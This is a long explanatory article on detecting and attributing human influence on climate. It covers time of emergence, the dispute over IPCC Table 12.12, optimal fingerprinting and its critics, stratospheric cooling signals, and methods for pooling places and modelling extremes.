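The baseline matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a place started warming by 0.02 °C a year in 1970, with noise of 0.5 °C. The signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1 after 25 years, in 1995, if the change is measured from the climate before 1970, but only around 2020 if it is measured from the average of 1986–2005. Hawkins and Sutton chose a recent baseline because they considered it the most relevant to adaptation. King and colleagues object that using such a baseline means implicitly assuming that society has already adapted fully to the warming so far. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know how far people have changed the climate or how soon it will differ from what people are used to.

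Researchers also have to decide which fluctuations to count as noise. Some earlier studies used the variability of 20-year averages, which is smaller than that of single years and so gives earlier dates of emergence. Hawkins and Sutton used single years because they thought these were more relevant to people who have to adapt.

Averaging over a large area also reduces the noise, since a wet year in one region often coincides with a dry year in another. In the simulations of King and colleagues, the change in rainfall on the wettest day of the season typically emerged around 2000 when averaged over the world, but at most individual places on land it did not emerge before the simulations ended. A statement that heavy rain has or has not emerged therefore means little unless it gives the size of the area.

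Models disagree about both the signal and the noise. In the three regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined closely, the emergence dates from different models spanned at least 30 years, and in some cases as much as 60. In some parts of the world, the noisiest models had about three times the year-to-year variability of the quietest. In the six models that King and colleagues used, however, most of the spread in dates came from differences in the signal, and little came from differences in the noise. Models may disagree about the signal partly because they treat sulphate and other particles differently. These particles cooled the climate in the middle of the 20th century. In *Emergence of heat extremes attributable to anthropogenic influences*, King, Black and colleagues (2016) found that this cooling delayed emergence in parts of the northern hemisphere. They could attribute heat extremes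 to human influence from the 1930s globally, but only from the 1980s in many regions.

Even with a perfect model, natural variability would leave the date uncertain. Schuhen and colleagues illustrate this with 40 runs of a single model under high emissions, in which they tested for changes in the hottest day of the year in northern Europe. The test detected a change from the 1981–2000 window onwards in 34 runs but not in the other six, although the forcing was identical. The real climate is equivalent to a single run and could have resembled any of the 40.

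Schuhen and colleagues gave more weight to models that match past observations and less to models closely related to others. This should make the emergence dates more reliable, but some of the precipitation results still look fragile. In a few regions, the change in the wettest day from June to August emerges with low emissions but not with high emissions, although the changes are much larger with high emissions. More warming should not normally hide a change, so chance or some feature of the method may be responsible.

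The dates for average temperature are more reliable. In *Early and widespread emergence of regional warming is robust to observational and model uncertainty*, Shaw and Lenssen (2025) compared observed trends with the trends that arise by chance in simulations of the pre-industrial climate. They used 200 possible reconstructions of past temperatures from each of two data sets, because historical records contain errors and gaps, and noise estimates from four models. They counted warming as having emerged only if it had emerged in 95 per cent of the combinations. This strict rule delayed the estimated date of emergence by more than ten years over three-quarters of the land surface. Even so, warming had emerged over more than 90 per cent of land by 2020.

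### The dispute over Table 12.12

In 2025, a disagreement over what emergence means entered the US political debate about climate change. It concerned Table 12.12 in the IPCC's 2021 report, which lists whether a signal has emerged, or is expected to, for many kinds of climate hazard. The US Department of Energy's Climate Working Group summarized the table as showing no evidence so far of emergence in river floods, heavy precipitation, drought, fire weather, severe windstorms or tropical cyclones. From this the group concluded that it was "not currently possible to attribute changes in most extreme weather types to human influences".

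The climate scientist Andrew Dessler replied in *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?* that the group had confused emergence with detection and attribution. In his account, scientists detect a change when the average of the latest 30 years differs significantly from the pre-industrial average, however small the difference. Emergence requires a much larger change. He first wrote that the new average had to exceed the largest pre-industrial value, but later added a correction saying he should have used the standard deviation of pre-industrial values rather than their full range.

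The correction matters because his original definition would have set a very high threshold, which would also have risen with the length of the record. In a century of annual values from a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and in a thousand years it is more than 3.

His main point still holds with the corrected definition. A 30-year average varies by chance much less than a single year does. It differs significantly from a 50-year baseline once the climate has shifted by about 0.46 standard deviations, less than half the shift that a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 requires. The climate at the invented weather station has shifted by 0.75 standard deviations, so a researcher with enough years of data would probably detect the change even though it has not emerged.

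Roger Pielke Jr., who had also criticized the National Academies panel, defended the working group in *Bunk from the Brink*. He pointed out that Dessler's original definition appears nowhere in the IPCC report. The IPCC definition he quotes is the time when a human signal "is statistically detected to emerge" from natural variability in a specific region. He argued that detection and emergence are therefore conceptually identical for past climate.

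The IPCC's text supports each of them in part. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, emergence is the appearance of "novel conditions" in a region, and scientists often express it as a signal-to-noise ratio that passes a threshold. The IPCC used a threshold of 2 for its maps of regional average temperature. By that standard, Dessler is right that a change can be detectable long before it emerges. In the trend table above, the gap between detection and emergence is 19 years for noise of 0.5 °C and more than a century for noise of 2 °C.

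However, the passage explaining Table 12.12, which Pielke also quotes, allows two criteria for emergence. One is that the signal exceeds a threshold, usually some measure of natural variability. The other is that the distribution of an index becomes significantly different from that of a reference period. Schuhen and colleagues use the second criterion, which is a form of detection. Dessler's claim that emergence is "all about the size of the influence" therefore describes only part of the IPCC's usage. Ken Rice's defence of him in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*, on the blog And Then There's Physics, has the same problem. Rice says that emergence formally means a change of more than one standard deviation, but the IPCC passage does not fix a single threshold. He also reports that one of the IPCC's coordinating lead authors made a comment consistent with Dessler's view, but does not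 quote it.

Neither criterion justifies the working group's conclusion. If a signal has emerged in a region, scientists have detected it there, but they may still be able to detect a signal that hasn't emerged in individual regions. Attribution studies can combine many regions and look for a predicted pattern instead of testing each region separately. In another chapter, which Dessler quotes, the IPCC concluded that most of the observed intensification of heavy precipitation over land is "likely due to anthropogenic influence". The working group noticed that this chapter seemed to disagree with Table 12.12 and supposed that different authors had reached different judgements. The simulations of King and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, because the change in heavy precipitation emerges decades earlier in the global average than at most individual places.

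Pielke would change the working group's sentence to say that it is not yet possible "to detect or attribute with high confidence" changes to date in most types of extreme weather. This version is easier to defend, because "likely" in IPCC language means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and the evidence for several other extremes is weaker than for heavy rain. But it depends on the strength of all the evidence for each type of extreme, so a table of emergence in separate regions is not enough to settle it.

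## Fingerprints: looking for a predicted pattern

A researcher who knows what pattern a cause should produce can detect its effect before that effect is clear in any one place. In climate science, a fingerprint is the pattern of change across places, variables or times that a model predicts for one forcing. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper, whereas a brighter Sun should warm both. A large volcanic eruption should cool the surface for a year or two.

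The standard way to look for these patterns is optimal fingerprinting, which goes back to the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann. In *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-Dependent Climate Change* (1993), he applied it to signals that change over time and involve several variables. In 1999 Myles Allen and Simon Tett presented the method as a regression, which fits the observations as a weighted sum of the predicted patterns. Many later studies build on their version.

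### From simulations to a scaling factor

In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied surface temperatures from 1951 to 2020. They are a different team from the one that calculated lead times for trends. They divided the globe into 54 large boxes and averaged the temperature in each box over five-year periods. Excluding gaps in the record, they had 696 averages to explain.

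To predict the response to each forcing, they used climate model runs in which only that forcing changed. One set included only the rise in greenhouse gases, another only particles from human activity, and a third only natural forcings. Each set contained 40 or more runs, and averaging them removed most of the simulated weather. This gave a fingerprint for each forcing, with one predicted value for each of the 696 observations.

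To estimate the noise, they cut 29 control runs into 181 segments of 70 years and treated each segment as a possible history of an undisturbed climate. The segments show how much each of the 696 numbers varies by chance and which of them tend to vary together. A table of this information is called a covariance matrix.

The regression then takes the form

observations = b₁ × (greenhouse gas pattern) + b₂ × (particle pattern) + b₃ × (natural pattern) + noise

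Each b is a scaling factor, the number by which the researcher multiplies a fingerprint to get the best match with the observations. If the confidence interval for a scaling factor lies entirely above zero, the researcher has detected that forcing. If the interval also includes one, the observed response is consistent with the size the models predicted. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2 would meet both conditions. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 would still count as detection, but would mean the models overestimate the response.

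A scaling factor consistent with one strengthens the case for attribution, because an unrelated cause that happened to produce a similar pattern would probably not produce it at the predicted size. But it strengthens the case much only if the interval is narrow, since an interval from 0.1 to 5 also includes one.

The covariance matrix is the weak point of the procedure. For 696 observations, it contains more than 240,000 distinct numbers, too many to estimate reliably from 181 segments. Many researchers therefore keep only the few patterns that account for most of the variability in the control runs, or use statistical techniques that stabilize the whole matrix.

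Allen and Tett proposed the residual consistency test, which compares the residuals left after the fit with the variability in the control runs. The researcher squares the residuals, scales them by the simulated noise and adds them up. Chen, Chen and Mu (2022) explain in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* that if the simulated noise is realistic, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of noise patterns kept minus the number of scaling factors. With ten patterns and two scaling factors, the sum averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only 5 per cent of the time. A larger sum suggests that the models understate natural variability, in which case the confidence intervals are too narrow.

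Passing this test is only mildly reassuring. If the real noise had twice the variance of the simulated noise, the sum in this example would exceed 15.5 only about 46 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues consider the test's power unclear and suggest comparing the test with the likelihood ratio test.

### Giving quiet variables more weight

The word "optimal" refers to how the regression weights the observations. Suppose a model predicts a change of 1.0 in variable A and 0.5 in variable B. Their noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B. The best weight for each variable is its predicted change divided by the variance of its noise, which is 1.0/1.0² = 1 for A and 0.5/0.1² = 50 for B. Weighting by predicted change alone would instead give A twice the weight of B.

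| Weighting | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined signal | Combined noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 50 | 26 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

In a test at the 5 per cent level that looks only for a change in the predicted direction, a ratio of 1.25 gives a statistical power of about 35 per cent, and a ratio of 5.1 gives more than 99.9 per cent. The researcher who ignores the noise would do better to leave A out, even though A has the larger change.

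When the noise is independent, the square of the combined signal-to-noise ratio is the sum of the squares of the separate ratios. Here the separate ratios are 1 and 5, so the combined ratio is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. Twenty-five independent regions with a ratio of only 0.5 each would have a combined ratio of 2.5, which is why scientists can detect a global signal that has not emerged in any single region.

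For many variables with correlated noise, the general formula is

b = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

where y is the list of observations, X has one column for each fingerprint and C is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the fingerprints are exact, the variance of the estimate is (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹. No other unbiased weighted sum of the observations has a smaller variance, provided that C is correct. Li and colleagues call "optimal" a misnomer because in practice researchers have to estimate C.

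Correlations in the noise can make a fingerprint easier or harder to detect. Suppose a model predicts that two latitude bands will each cool by 1 °C, and each has noise of 1 °C. If chance warming in one band usually comes with cooling in the other (a correlation of −0.8), much of the noise cancels when the researcher adds the bands together, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.2. If the bands tend to warm and cool together (a correlation of +0.8), the ratio is only 1.05. A fingerprint is therefore easiest to detect when its pattern differs from the usual patterns of natural variability.

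### Cooling in the stratosphere

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple climate model to predict that more carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, roughly the lowest 15 km of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the lower layer, but in the thin air higher up it mainly radiates heat to space. Measurements from weather balloons and satellites later confirmed the prediction.

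*Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) was the first fingerprint study to include temperatures at altitudes of 25 to 50 km. Including them increased the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. This part of the stratosphere cooled by 1 to 2 °C between 1986 and 2022, and its natural fluctuations are small. The human and natural patterns also differ, since human influence cools the stratosphere at all latitudes while the main natural fluctuations warm some areas and cool others.

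Two years later, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, worked out when scientists could first have detected this signal. They supposed that accurate measurements of the atmosphere had begun in 1860 and used simulations from nine climate models in place of the missing record. Santer's lecture slides illustrate how to find the detection date by comparing the trend in the signal with trends that arise by chance, which shrink as the record lengthens.

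Scientists could have identified the human-caused cooling with high confidence by about 1885, within 25 years of the start of monitoring. If the measurements had covered only the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the date would have been 1894. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* notes that carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. The warming of the troposphere, where people live, would not have emerged until the second half of the 20th century, partly because the human and natural patterns are more alike there.

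The 1885 date depends on the models having realistic natural variability. The researchers compared the models with observations and found no errors that would overturn their result. But global satellite records begin only in the late 1970s, so nobody can directly check how much the stratosphere fluctuated in the 19th century.

*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* describes a thought experiment in which accurate measurements of stratospheric ozone began in 1950. Scientists could probably have identified human-caused depletion by 1957. More ozone was lost at higher latitudes, but they would have seen the depletion first in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone varied less from natural causes.

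The best evidence of a cause may therefore come from a variable that has little natural variation and is far from the harm. Cooling at an altitude of 40 km does no damage to crops or cities, but it shows that carbon dioxide is changing the atmosphere as predicted. Estimating how much more often a city will have a dangerous heat wave requires a further model that connects the cooling to heat waves.

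A prediction also has to guide the choice of variable, because someone who searched hundreds of variables with little natural variation would find several that had changed by chance. Manabe and Wetherald predicted that the stratosphere would cool before anyone had records long enough to test the prediction.

### Converting yearly maxima to probabilities

Extremes do not fit easily into this framework. The usual calculations assume that the noise follows a bell curve, but the heaviest rainfall of the year is occasionally far above its average. Rainfall also varies so much from place to place that a few very wet locations can dominate a regional average.

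Min, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Human contribution to more-intense precipitation extremes*, dealt with both problems by converting each yearly maximum into a probability. At each location they fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, the standard curve for yearly maxima. It gives the probability that a year's maximum is below x as

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location of the curve and σ its spread. The shape parameter, ξ, determines how quickly probability falls as events get larger, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail. The researchers then replaced each maximum with the value of F at that maximum, which lies between 0 and 1.

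Suppose a wet place has μ = 50 mm, σ = 12 mm and ξ = 0.1. If the wettest day of one year brings 80 mm, the expression in square brackets is 1.25 and F is 0.90. At a dry place with μ = 10 mm, σ = 4 mm and the same ξ, a maximum of 20 mm also gives 0.90. Each place would see a maximum at least that large in about one year in ten, so the two years count equally in an average of F.

Because the curve for each location stays the same throughout the record, the values of F tend to rise over time if heavy rain is intensifying. Min and colleagues averaged these values over five-year periods and large regions, which also brings the noise closer to a bell curve. They used the averages as the observations in an ordinary fingerprint regression. Zwiers, one of the study's authors, lists other options in his lecture slides, including averaging the extremes without converting them and looking for the fingerprint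 in the parameters of the fitted curves.

The data came from about 6,000 stations, mostly in the northern hemisphere, and covered 1951 to 1999. For both the wettest day and the wettest five days of the year, the scaling factor for human influence was significantly above zero. Min and colleagues described this as the first formal identification of a human contribution to heavier extreme rainfall. They detected it in averages over continents or the hemisphere, but not over smaller areas.

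The best estimates of the scaling factor were above one, which suggests that the models underestimated the increase. No individual simulation had a trend as strong as the observed one. The models may respond too weakly to warming, but gaps in the observations or missing forcings could also explain some of the difference.

Min and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the estimated natural variability doubled, and the human signal generally remained detectable. This result is stronger evidence than passing a residual test. Because they kept only four noise patterns and fitted one scaling factor, the residual test would detect a doubling of the true variance only about a quarter of the time.

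Later studies have longer records and can separate the forcings better. *Determining the anthropogenic greenhouse gas contribution to the observed intensification of extreme precipitation* reports that the effect of greenhouse gases on yearly precipitation maxima from 1951 to 2015 is clearly distinct from the effects of particles and natural forcings, over global land and in most of the regions studied. Dai and colleagues found that extreme precipitation intensified significantly in every season across the northern hemisphere between 1950 and 2018. They attribute more than 70 per cent of the trend to greenhouse gases. The increase was weaker from June to August than in the colder seasons, and sparse data limit confidence in the results for the southern hemisphere.

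Scientists have also applied fingerprints to the weather behind large fires. *The emerging human fingerprint on global extreme fire weather* (2026) counts the days each year on which a combined index of heat, dryness and wind exceeds its 95th percentile. The increase from 1980 to 2023 can be distinguished from natural variability at 99 per cent confidence.

These studies of rain and fire weather show that a forcing has changed moderately rare extremes over large areas, so they are only indirect evidence about a particular city's 100-year flood.

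### McKitrick's criticisms

In *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, the economist Ross McKitrick argues that the statistical basis of this method is unsound, summarizing a critique of Allen and Tett that he published in 2021. His main objection is that they left out a condition the regression needs, which is that the noise must average zero whatever the values of the fingerprints. If the regression omits an influence whose pattern resembles a fingerprint, the scaling factor will include some of that influence's effect. For example, if cities had grown around many of the thermometers, the regression might attribute some of the urban warming to greenhouse gases.

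McKitrick says he ran fingerprint regressions with nine climate models and that they routinely failed standard tests of this condition. When he applied standard remedies, the greenhouse gas signal was no longer detectable. These results come from a draft that the *Journal of Climate* rejected. He says it was rejected because one reviewer and the editor disliked his alternative method. The critique he published in 2021 contains only the theoretical argument.

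He also considers the method circular, because the climate models that supply the noise estimate already have built into them the assumptions that greenhouse gases matter and that natural processes cannot produce large changes. He complains that Allen and Tett never stated mathematically what their residual test was testing, and that a badly biased regression could still pass it.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the dispute and agreed that Allen and Tett had not stated the missing condition, though they think the two assumed it. They concluded that the method survives much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and reproduce the noise covariance of the real climate. They consider independence easier to defend. If the covariance is wrong, the scaling factors remain unbiased but are no longer as precise as possible. They also stated formally that the residual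 test examines whether the simulated and real covariances are equal.

This answers part of the charge of circularity. Greenhouse gases do not change in the control runs, so the weights contain no response to them, and poor weights make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. However, the noise estimate also determines the width of the confidence intervals, so McKitrick is right to worry that models with too little natural variability would produce false detections.

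The reply to his main objection is weaker. Independent control runs prevent the weights from introducing a bias, but they cannot show that the regression includes every important influence. Scientists need other evidence for that, such as the cooling of the stratosphere at 40 km, which neither growing cities nor a brighter Sun would cause.

McKitrick also criticizes total least squares, which researchers adopted because the fingerprints themselves contain noise. A fingerprint is an average of a limited number of runs, so some simulated weather remains in it. With one fingerprint, if this noise has a quarter of the true pattern's variance, ordinary regression gives a scaling factor that is on average 0.8 times its true size. Total least squares corrects for this bias by allowing for errors in both the fingerprints and the observations.

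According to McKitrick, this technique often corrects too much and gives imprecise estimates that are too high. This can happen when the regression omits an influence on the observations, which adds scatter. Because the technique assumes that all scatter comes from noise of known relative size, it treats some of the added scatter as noise in the fingerprint and scales the fingerprint up too far.

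### A new estimator

Li and colleagues replaced total least squares with a method called estimating equations. In ordinary regression with one fingerprint, the scaling factor is the sum of the products of prediction and observation, divided by the sum of the squared predictions. Noise in the fingerprint inflates the sum of the squared predictions, so the new method estimates this inflation and subtracts it.

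It also requires far fewer estimates from the control runs. It weights the observations using only the covariances between places in the same five-year period, which it assumes stay constant over time. For the 54 global boxes, that means estimating about 1,500 distinct numbers instead of more than 240,000. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers still need to know how noise persists over time, which they get by resampling the control runs.

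With this method, Li and colleagues detected human influence on global temperature, and the scaling factor was consistent with one. They did not detect an effect from natural forcings. They multiplied each simulated response by its scaling factor to get the following contributions to the warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2020, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Forcing | Contribution to global temperature |
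|---|---|
| Human influence overall | 1.01 to 1.25 °C |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.70 to 2.11 °C |
| Particles from human activity | −0.89 to −0.42 °C |
| Natural forcings | −0.03 to 0.08 °C |

The observed warming was 1.21 °C. An earlier study based on total least squares had estimated the human contribution at 1.01 to 1.40 °C. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the technique that McKitrick criticized, but it still depends on control runs to estimate the noise and on the regression including the important influences.

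Li and colleagues also estimated how the variance of the simulated noise compares with that of the real noise. Globally the ratio was between 0.73 and 1.20, so the models may well have the right variance at that scale, but in many continents and smaller regions it differed significantly from one. Chen and colleagues' condition about the noise therefore seems reasonable for global temperature but doubtful for many regional studies. The new method allows for a difference in variance, but it assumes that the models have the right pattern of noise and ignores differences between climate models.

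The researchers detected human influence in almost every region they examined, with New Zealand as an exception. In several regions, including the Russian Arctic and the Tibetan Plateau, the models significantly overestimated the response.

Statisticians are still working on these problems. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution under a Latent Factor Model* (2026) proposes a method that allows the observations, the fingerprints and the control runs to have different levels of variability. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) introduces a new residual test and acknowledges, much as McKitrick had complained, that fingerprint researchers have paid little attention to checking whether their regressions are adequate.

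Li and colleagues also calculated when human influence could first have been detected in surface temperatures, using today's data and models but ending the record at earlier dates. With data from 1951 to 1990, their method did not detect it. With data to 1995 the detection was marginal, and by the time of the IPCC's third assessment in 2001 it was robust. The older method would have detected human influence in the record to 1990, but Li and colleagues think this would most likely have been an artefact, because that method's confidence intervals are much too narrow for short records.

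## Pooling places and less extreme events

A fingerprint study relies on a climate model to predict the pattern of change. Researchers can also pool places without predicting where the change will be. They measure how much of the land has changed and test whether chance could have produced that much change.

### Ignoring the map

In *Detection of spatially aggregated changes in temperature and precipitation extremes*, Fischer and Knutti (2014) studied hot and cold extremes, heavy precipitation and dry spells from 1960 to 2010. Local trends were often not significant, but when Fischer and Knutti combined the trends from around the world into one distribution, it differed clearly from what natural variability would produce. They detected that both heavy precipitation and hot extremes had intensified.

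To use this method, a researcher picks a yearly measure, such as the heaviest five-day rainfall, and fits a trend to it at every point on a grid of the world's land. She then works out what share of the land has a trend of each size, regardless of where. She compares this distribution with the one expected in an unchanging climate, which is centred on zero but wide, because natural variability alone gives almost every place some trend over 50 years. If heavy rain has intensified, the observed distribution will lie further to the right, even if few individual trends are larger than chance could produce.

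Fischer, Beyerle and Knutti (2013), in *Robust spatially aggregated projections of climate extremes*, applied the same idea to projected changes between 20-year averages. They used 21 runs of one climate model, which make 210 possible pairs. The differences between the two runs in each pair over the same period show how far 20-year averages would differ by chance in an unchanging climate.

The runs differed in particular regions. In eastern North America, heavy rainfall had no trend until 2060 in some runs and increased at twice the average rate in others. But the share of the world's land that changed was similar across runs. The hottest day of the year was significantly hotter in 2016–2035 than in 1986–2005 on about 60 to 70 per cent of land, and the heaviest five-day rainfall was more than 10 per cent heavier on 20 to 30 per cent. Fischer and colleagues compare this to traffic accidents.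 Nobody can predict where in a city the next accident will happen, but a higher speed limit will cause more of them, and the city will need more ambulances.

Fischer's lecture slides, *A plethora of noise*, give a similar result for two different climate models. Over the period with observations, the models' maps of change in the wettest day of the year had a correlation of only 0.04. Their maps of the forced change alone had a correlation of 0.59, and their rates of increase were nearly the same, at 3.4 and 3.8 per cent per degree of warming. A model whose map looks wrong may therefore still have the right response to warming.

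The test's reliability depends on the estimate of natural variability. In the model that Fischer and colleagues used, heavy rain in the tropics varies less from year to year than in observations. This makes the distribution for an unchanging climate too narrow there, so a chance fluctuation could be mistaken for a real change. Fischer and Knutti found that models also tend to underestimate the observed intensification of heavy precipitation and overestimate that of hot extremes.

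### Shuffling the years

Researchers can shuffle the observations instead of using a model for the noise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A global, continental, and regional analysis of changes in extreme precipitation*, did this with records from 7,293 weather stations for 1950 to 2018. They tested each station for a trend in the year's heaviest one-day rainfall, at the 5 per cent significance level. If the climate were not changing, about 2.5 per cent of stations should have a significant increase by chance and another 2.5 per cent a significant decrease.

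Of the stations, 9.1 per cent had a significant increase and 2.1 per cent a significant decrease. To see how much these percentages could vary by chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the years 1,000 times and repeated the tests each time. They kept all the stations' values for a given year together, so stations soaked by the same storm system still had their high values in the same year. The observed share of significant increases was far outside the range from the shuffled records, while the share of decreases was well within it.

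If heavy rain had intensified everywhere, the share of stations with a significant increase, about 9 per cent, would equal the average power of the test at a single station. Yet the evidence from all the stations together is very strong. With power that low, the significant trends also exaggerate the true ones, so a map of the significant stations is a poor guide to where rain has intensified most. Sun and colleagues describe the locations of these stations as largely random. When they compared their results with those from records ending in 2000–2009, the typical rate of increase was about the same, but more of the stations had significant increases, probably because the records were longer.

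The evidence is weaker for smaller areas. Significant increases were more common than chance would explain in Europe, Asia and North America, but not in Africa, South America or Australasia, where stations are few or unevenly spread. Of 22 smaller regions, only seven had more significant increases in one-day rainfall than chance would explain.

### What correlated stations are worth

The western part of southern Africa was one of the regions that did not pass. Of its 249 stations, 20 (8 per cent) had a significant increase, compared with about six expected by chance. If the stations were independent, 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times. In the shuffled records, however, a share that high was not unusual enough to count as significant, because nearby stations tend to have the same wet years and the 20 may be recording much the same thing.

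A short calculation gives the cost of this dependence. Suppose a researcher averages k series, each with variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

The average of n independent series would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent series that would be equally informative:

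n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Number of stations | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A hundred stations with an average correlation ρ of 0.1 give about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding 900 more would raise that number by less than one. The effective number of stations never exceeds 1/ρ. A researcher therefore gains more from a few stations in distant, unrelated climates than from hundreds in a country that already has many. She also has to estimate ρ from the noise alone, because if she includes a shared trend, she will count part of the signal as dependence between stations.

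According to the detection-time formula, a doubling in the frequency of once-in-50-year floods takes about 450 years to detect at one place. Pooling a hundred places would cut this to less than five years if they were independent, but only to about 49 years if their yearly counts had a correlation of 0.1.

### The smallest area for a given date

Maraun (2013), in *When will trends in European mean and heavy daily precipitation emerge?*, calculated how the time of emergence depends on the size of the area over which precipitation is averaged. He used 13 simulations of Europe on a grid of 25 km squares and averaged over areas up to 525 km across. He counted a trend as emerged when the change since 2000 exceeded a chosen fraction of the year-to-year variability, from 10 to 50 per cent. These thresholds are well below the usual signal-to-noise ratios of 1 or 2. He chose them because he thought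 the change that matters to a planner depends on the cost of adapting to it.

With a threshold of 20 per cent, increases in heavy winter precipitation in northern Europe emerge within a few decades. In wide areas, the trend in heavy summer rain in a single square emerges only late this century or later. Averaging over a larger area generally makes the trend emerge earlier. This helps more for heavy precipitation than for average precipitation, and more in summer than in winter, because much heavy summer rain comes from storms so small that neighbouring squares often get different ones.

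Suppose the trend in one square would take 80 years to emerge. An area equivalent to four independent squares has half the noise, so if the trend is the same throughout, it emerges there after 40 years. It can't be detected within 40 years in any smaller area. Maraun calls this limit the minimum spatial scale, and it would remain even if the climate model were perfect.

He gives the example of a wine-grower deciding whether to plant a new grape variety. Vines live for 30 to 50 years, and the local trend may take about as long to emerge, so the investment may not be worthwhile for a single grower. A large cooperative could reasonably make the same investment, since it would pay off overall even if some members lost money.

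Averaging can also hide a change. In the Alps, increases on one side of the mountains may cancel decreases on the other, so the change appears to emerge unrealistically late in the average. Keeping the whole distribution of local trends avoids this problem, because opposite trends widen it. Sun and colleagues found opposite trends in the Russian Arctic, where the heaviest one-day rainfall increased significantly at 12 per cent of stations and decreased significantly at 18 per cent. Both shares were higher than expected by chance.

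### When extremes strike together

The risk to a region often depends on whether several places have extremes at the same time. Suppose each of two river basins has a dangerous downpour once in 100 years. If the downpours are independent, both basins will have one in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If they always coincide, both will have one once in 100 years. Joint disasters are too rare for researchers to measure their frequency directly, so they extrapolate from smaller events. They might find that when one basin has a ten-year downpour, the other does too half the time. If that is also true of 100-year downpours, both basins will have one about once in 200 years. But if the proportion falls to a tenth as downpours become more extreme, both will have one about once in 1,000 years.

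Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, tested how much such assumptions matter. They generated artificial data for two places from a statistical model, so they knew the true probability that the average of the two would exceed a high threshold. The estimated probability hardly changed when they distorted the distribution at each place but kept the right dependence between the places, whereas it was substantially biased when they used the right distributions with the wrong dependence.

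They then compared two methods for fitting such data. A standard method, the multivariate generalized Pareto distribution, assumes that dependence stays equally strong however extreme the events are. The other allows dependence to weaken as events become more extreme. For an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, the standard method's typical error was 0.21 to 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the other. Castro-Camilo helped develop the second method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The standard method did almost as badly on data in which dependence persisted, so its assumption about dependence can't be the only reason for its errors.

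The dependence between places may differ between the actual and the counterfactual world, so errors in the two probabilities may not cancel. Li and Castro-Camilo applied the methods to simulated precipitation over Europe and the United States. Judging by how well each method matched the dependence in the data, the standard method tended to attribute too much to human influence.

### Learning from smaller events

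Researchers can also get more data from a single place by counting less extreme events. If yearly floods and once-in-50-years floods always doubled in frequency together, researchers could show that the larger floods had become more frequent by counting the yearly ones for nine years.

De Haan, Klein Tank and Neves, in *On tail trend detection*, state this assumption precisely. They compare the probability that daily rainfall exceeds a high level x at time s with the same probability at time zero, and assume that as x increases,

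P(rainfall > x at time s)/P(rainfall > x at time 0) → e^(cs)

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the frequency of all sufficiently extreme events changes by the same factor. The researcher then needs to estimate only one number, c, and can use every fairly large event to estimate it.

This is reasonable for some kinds of change. Suppose all heavy rainfall becomes 7 per cent heavier and the shape parameter is 0.1, which is typical for rain. Far out in such a tail, the probability of exceeding a level is proportional to that level raised to the power −1/0.1, or −10. The frequency of rainfall above any very high level therefore rises by a factor of 1.07¹⁰, or about 2.

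The assumption fails for heat at the invented weather station, where yearly maxima follow a bell curve. With 1.5 °C of warming, years that reach 34 °C (about one in six before) become 2.5 times as frequent, those that reach 37 °C become 6.5 times as frequent, and those that reach 39 °C almost 13 times. Someone who used the 2.5-fold increase to estimate the change in the worst heat would greatly underestimate it.

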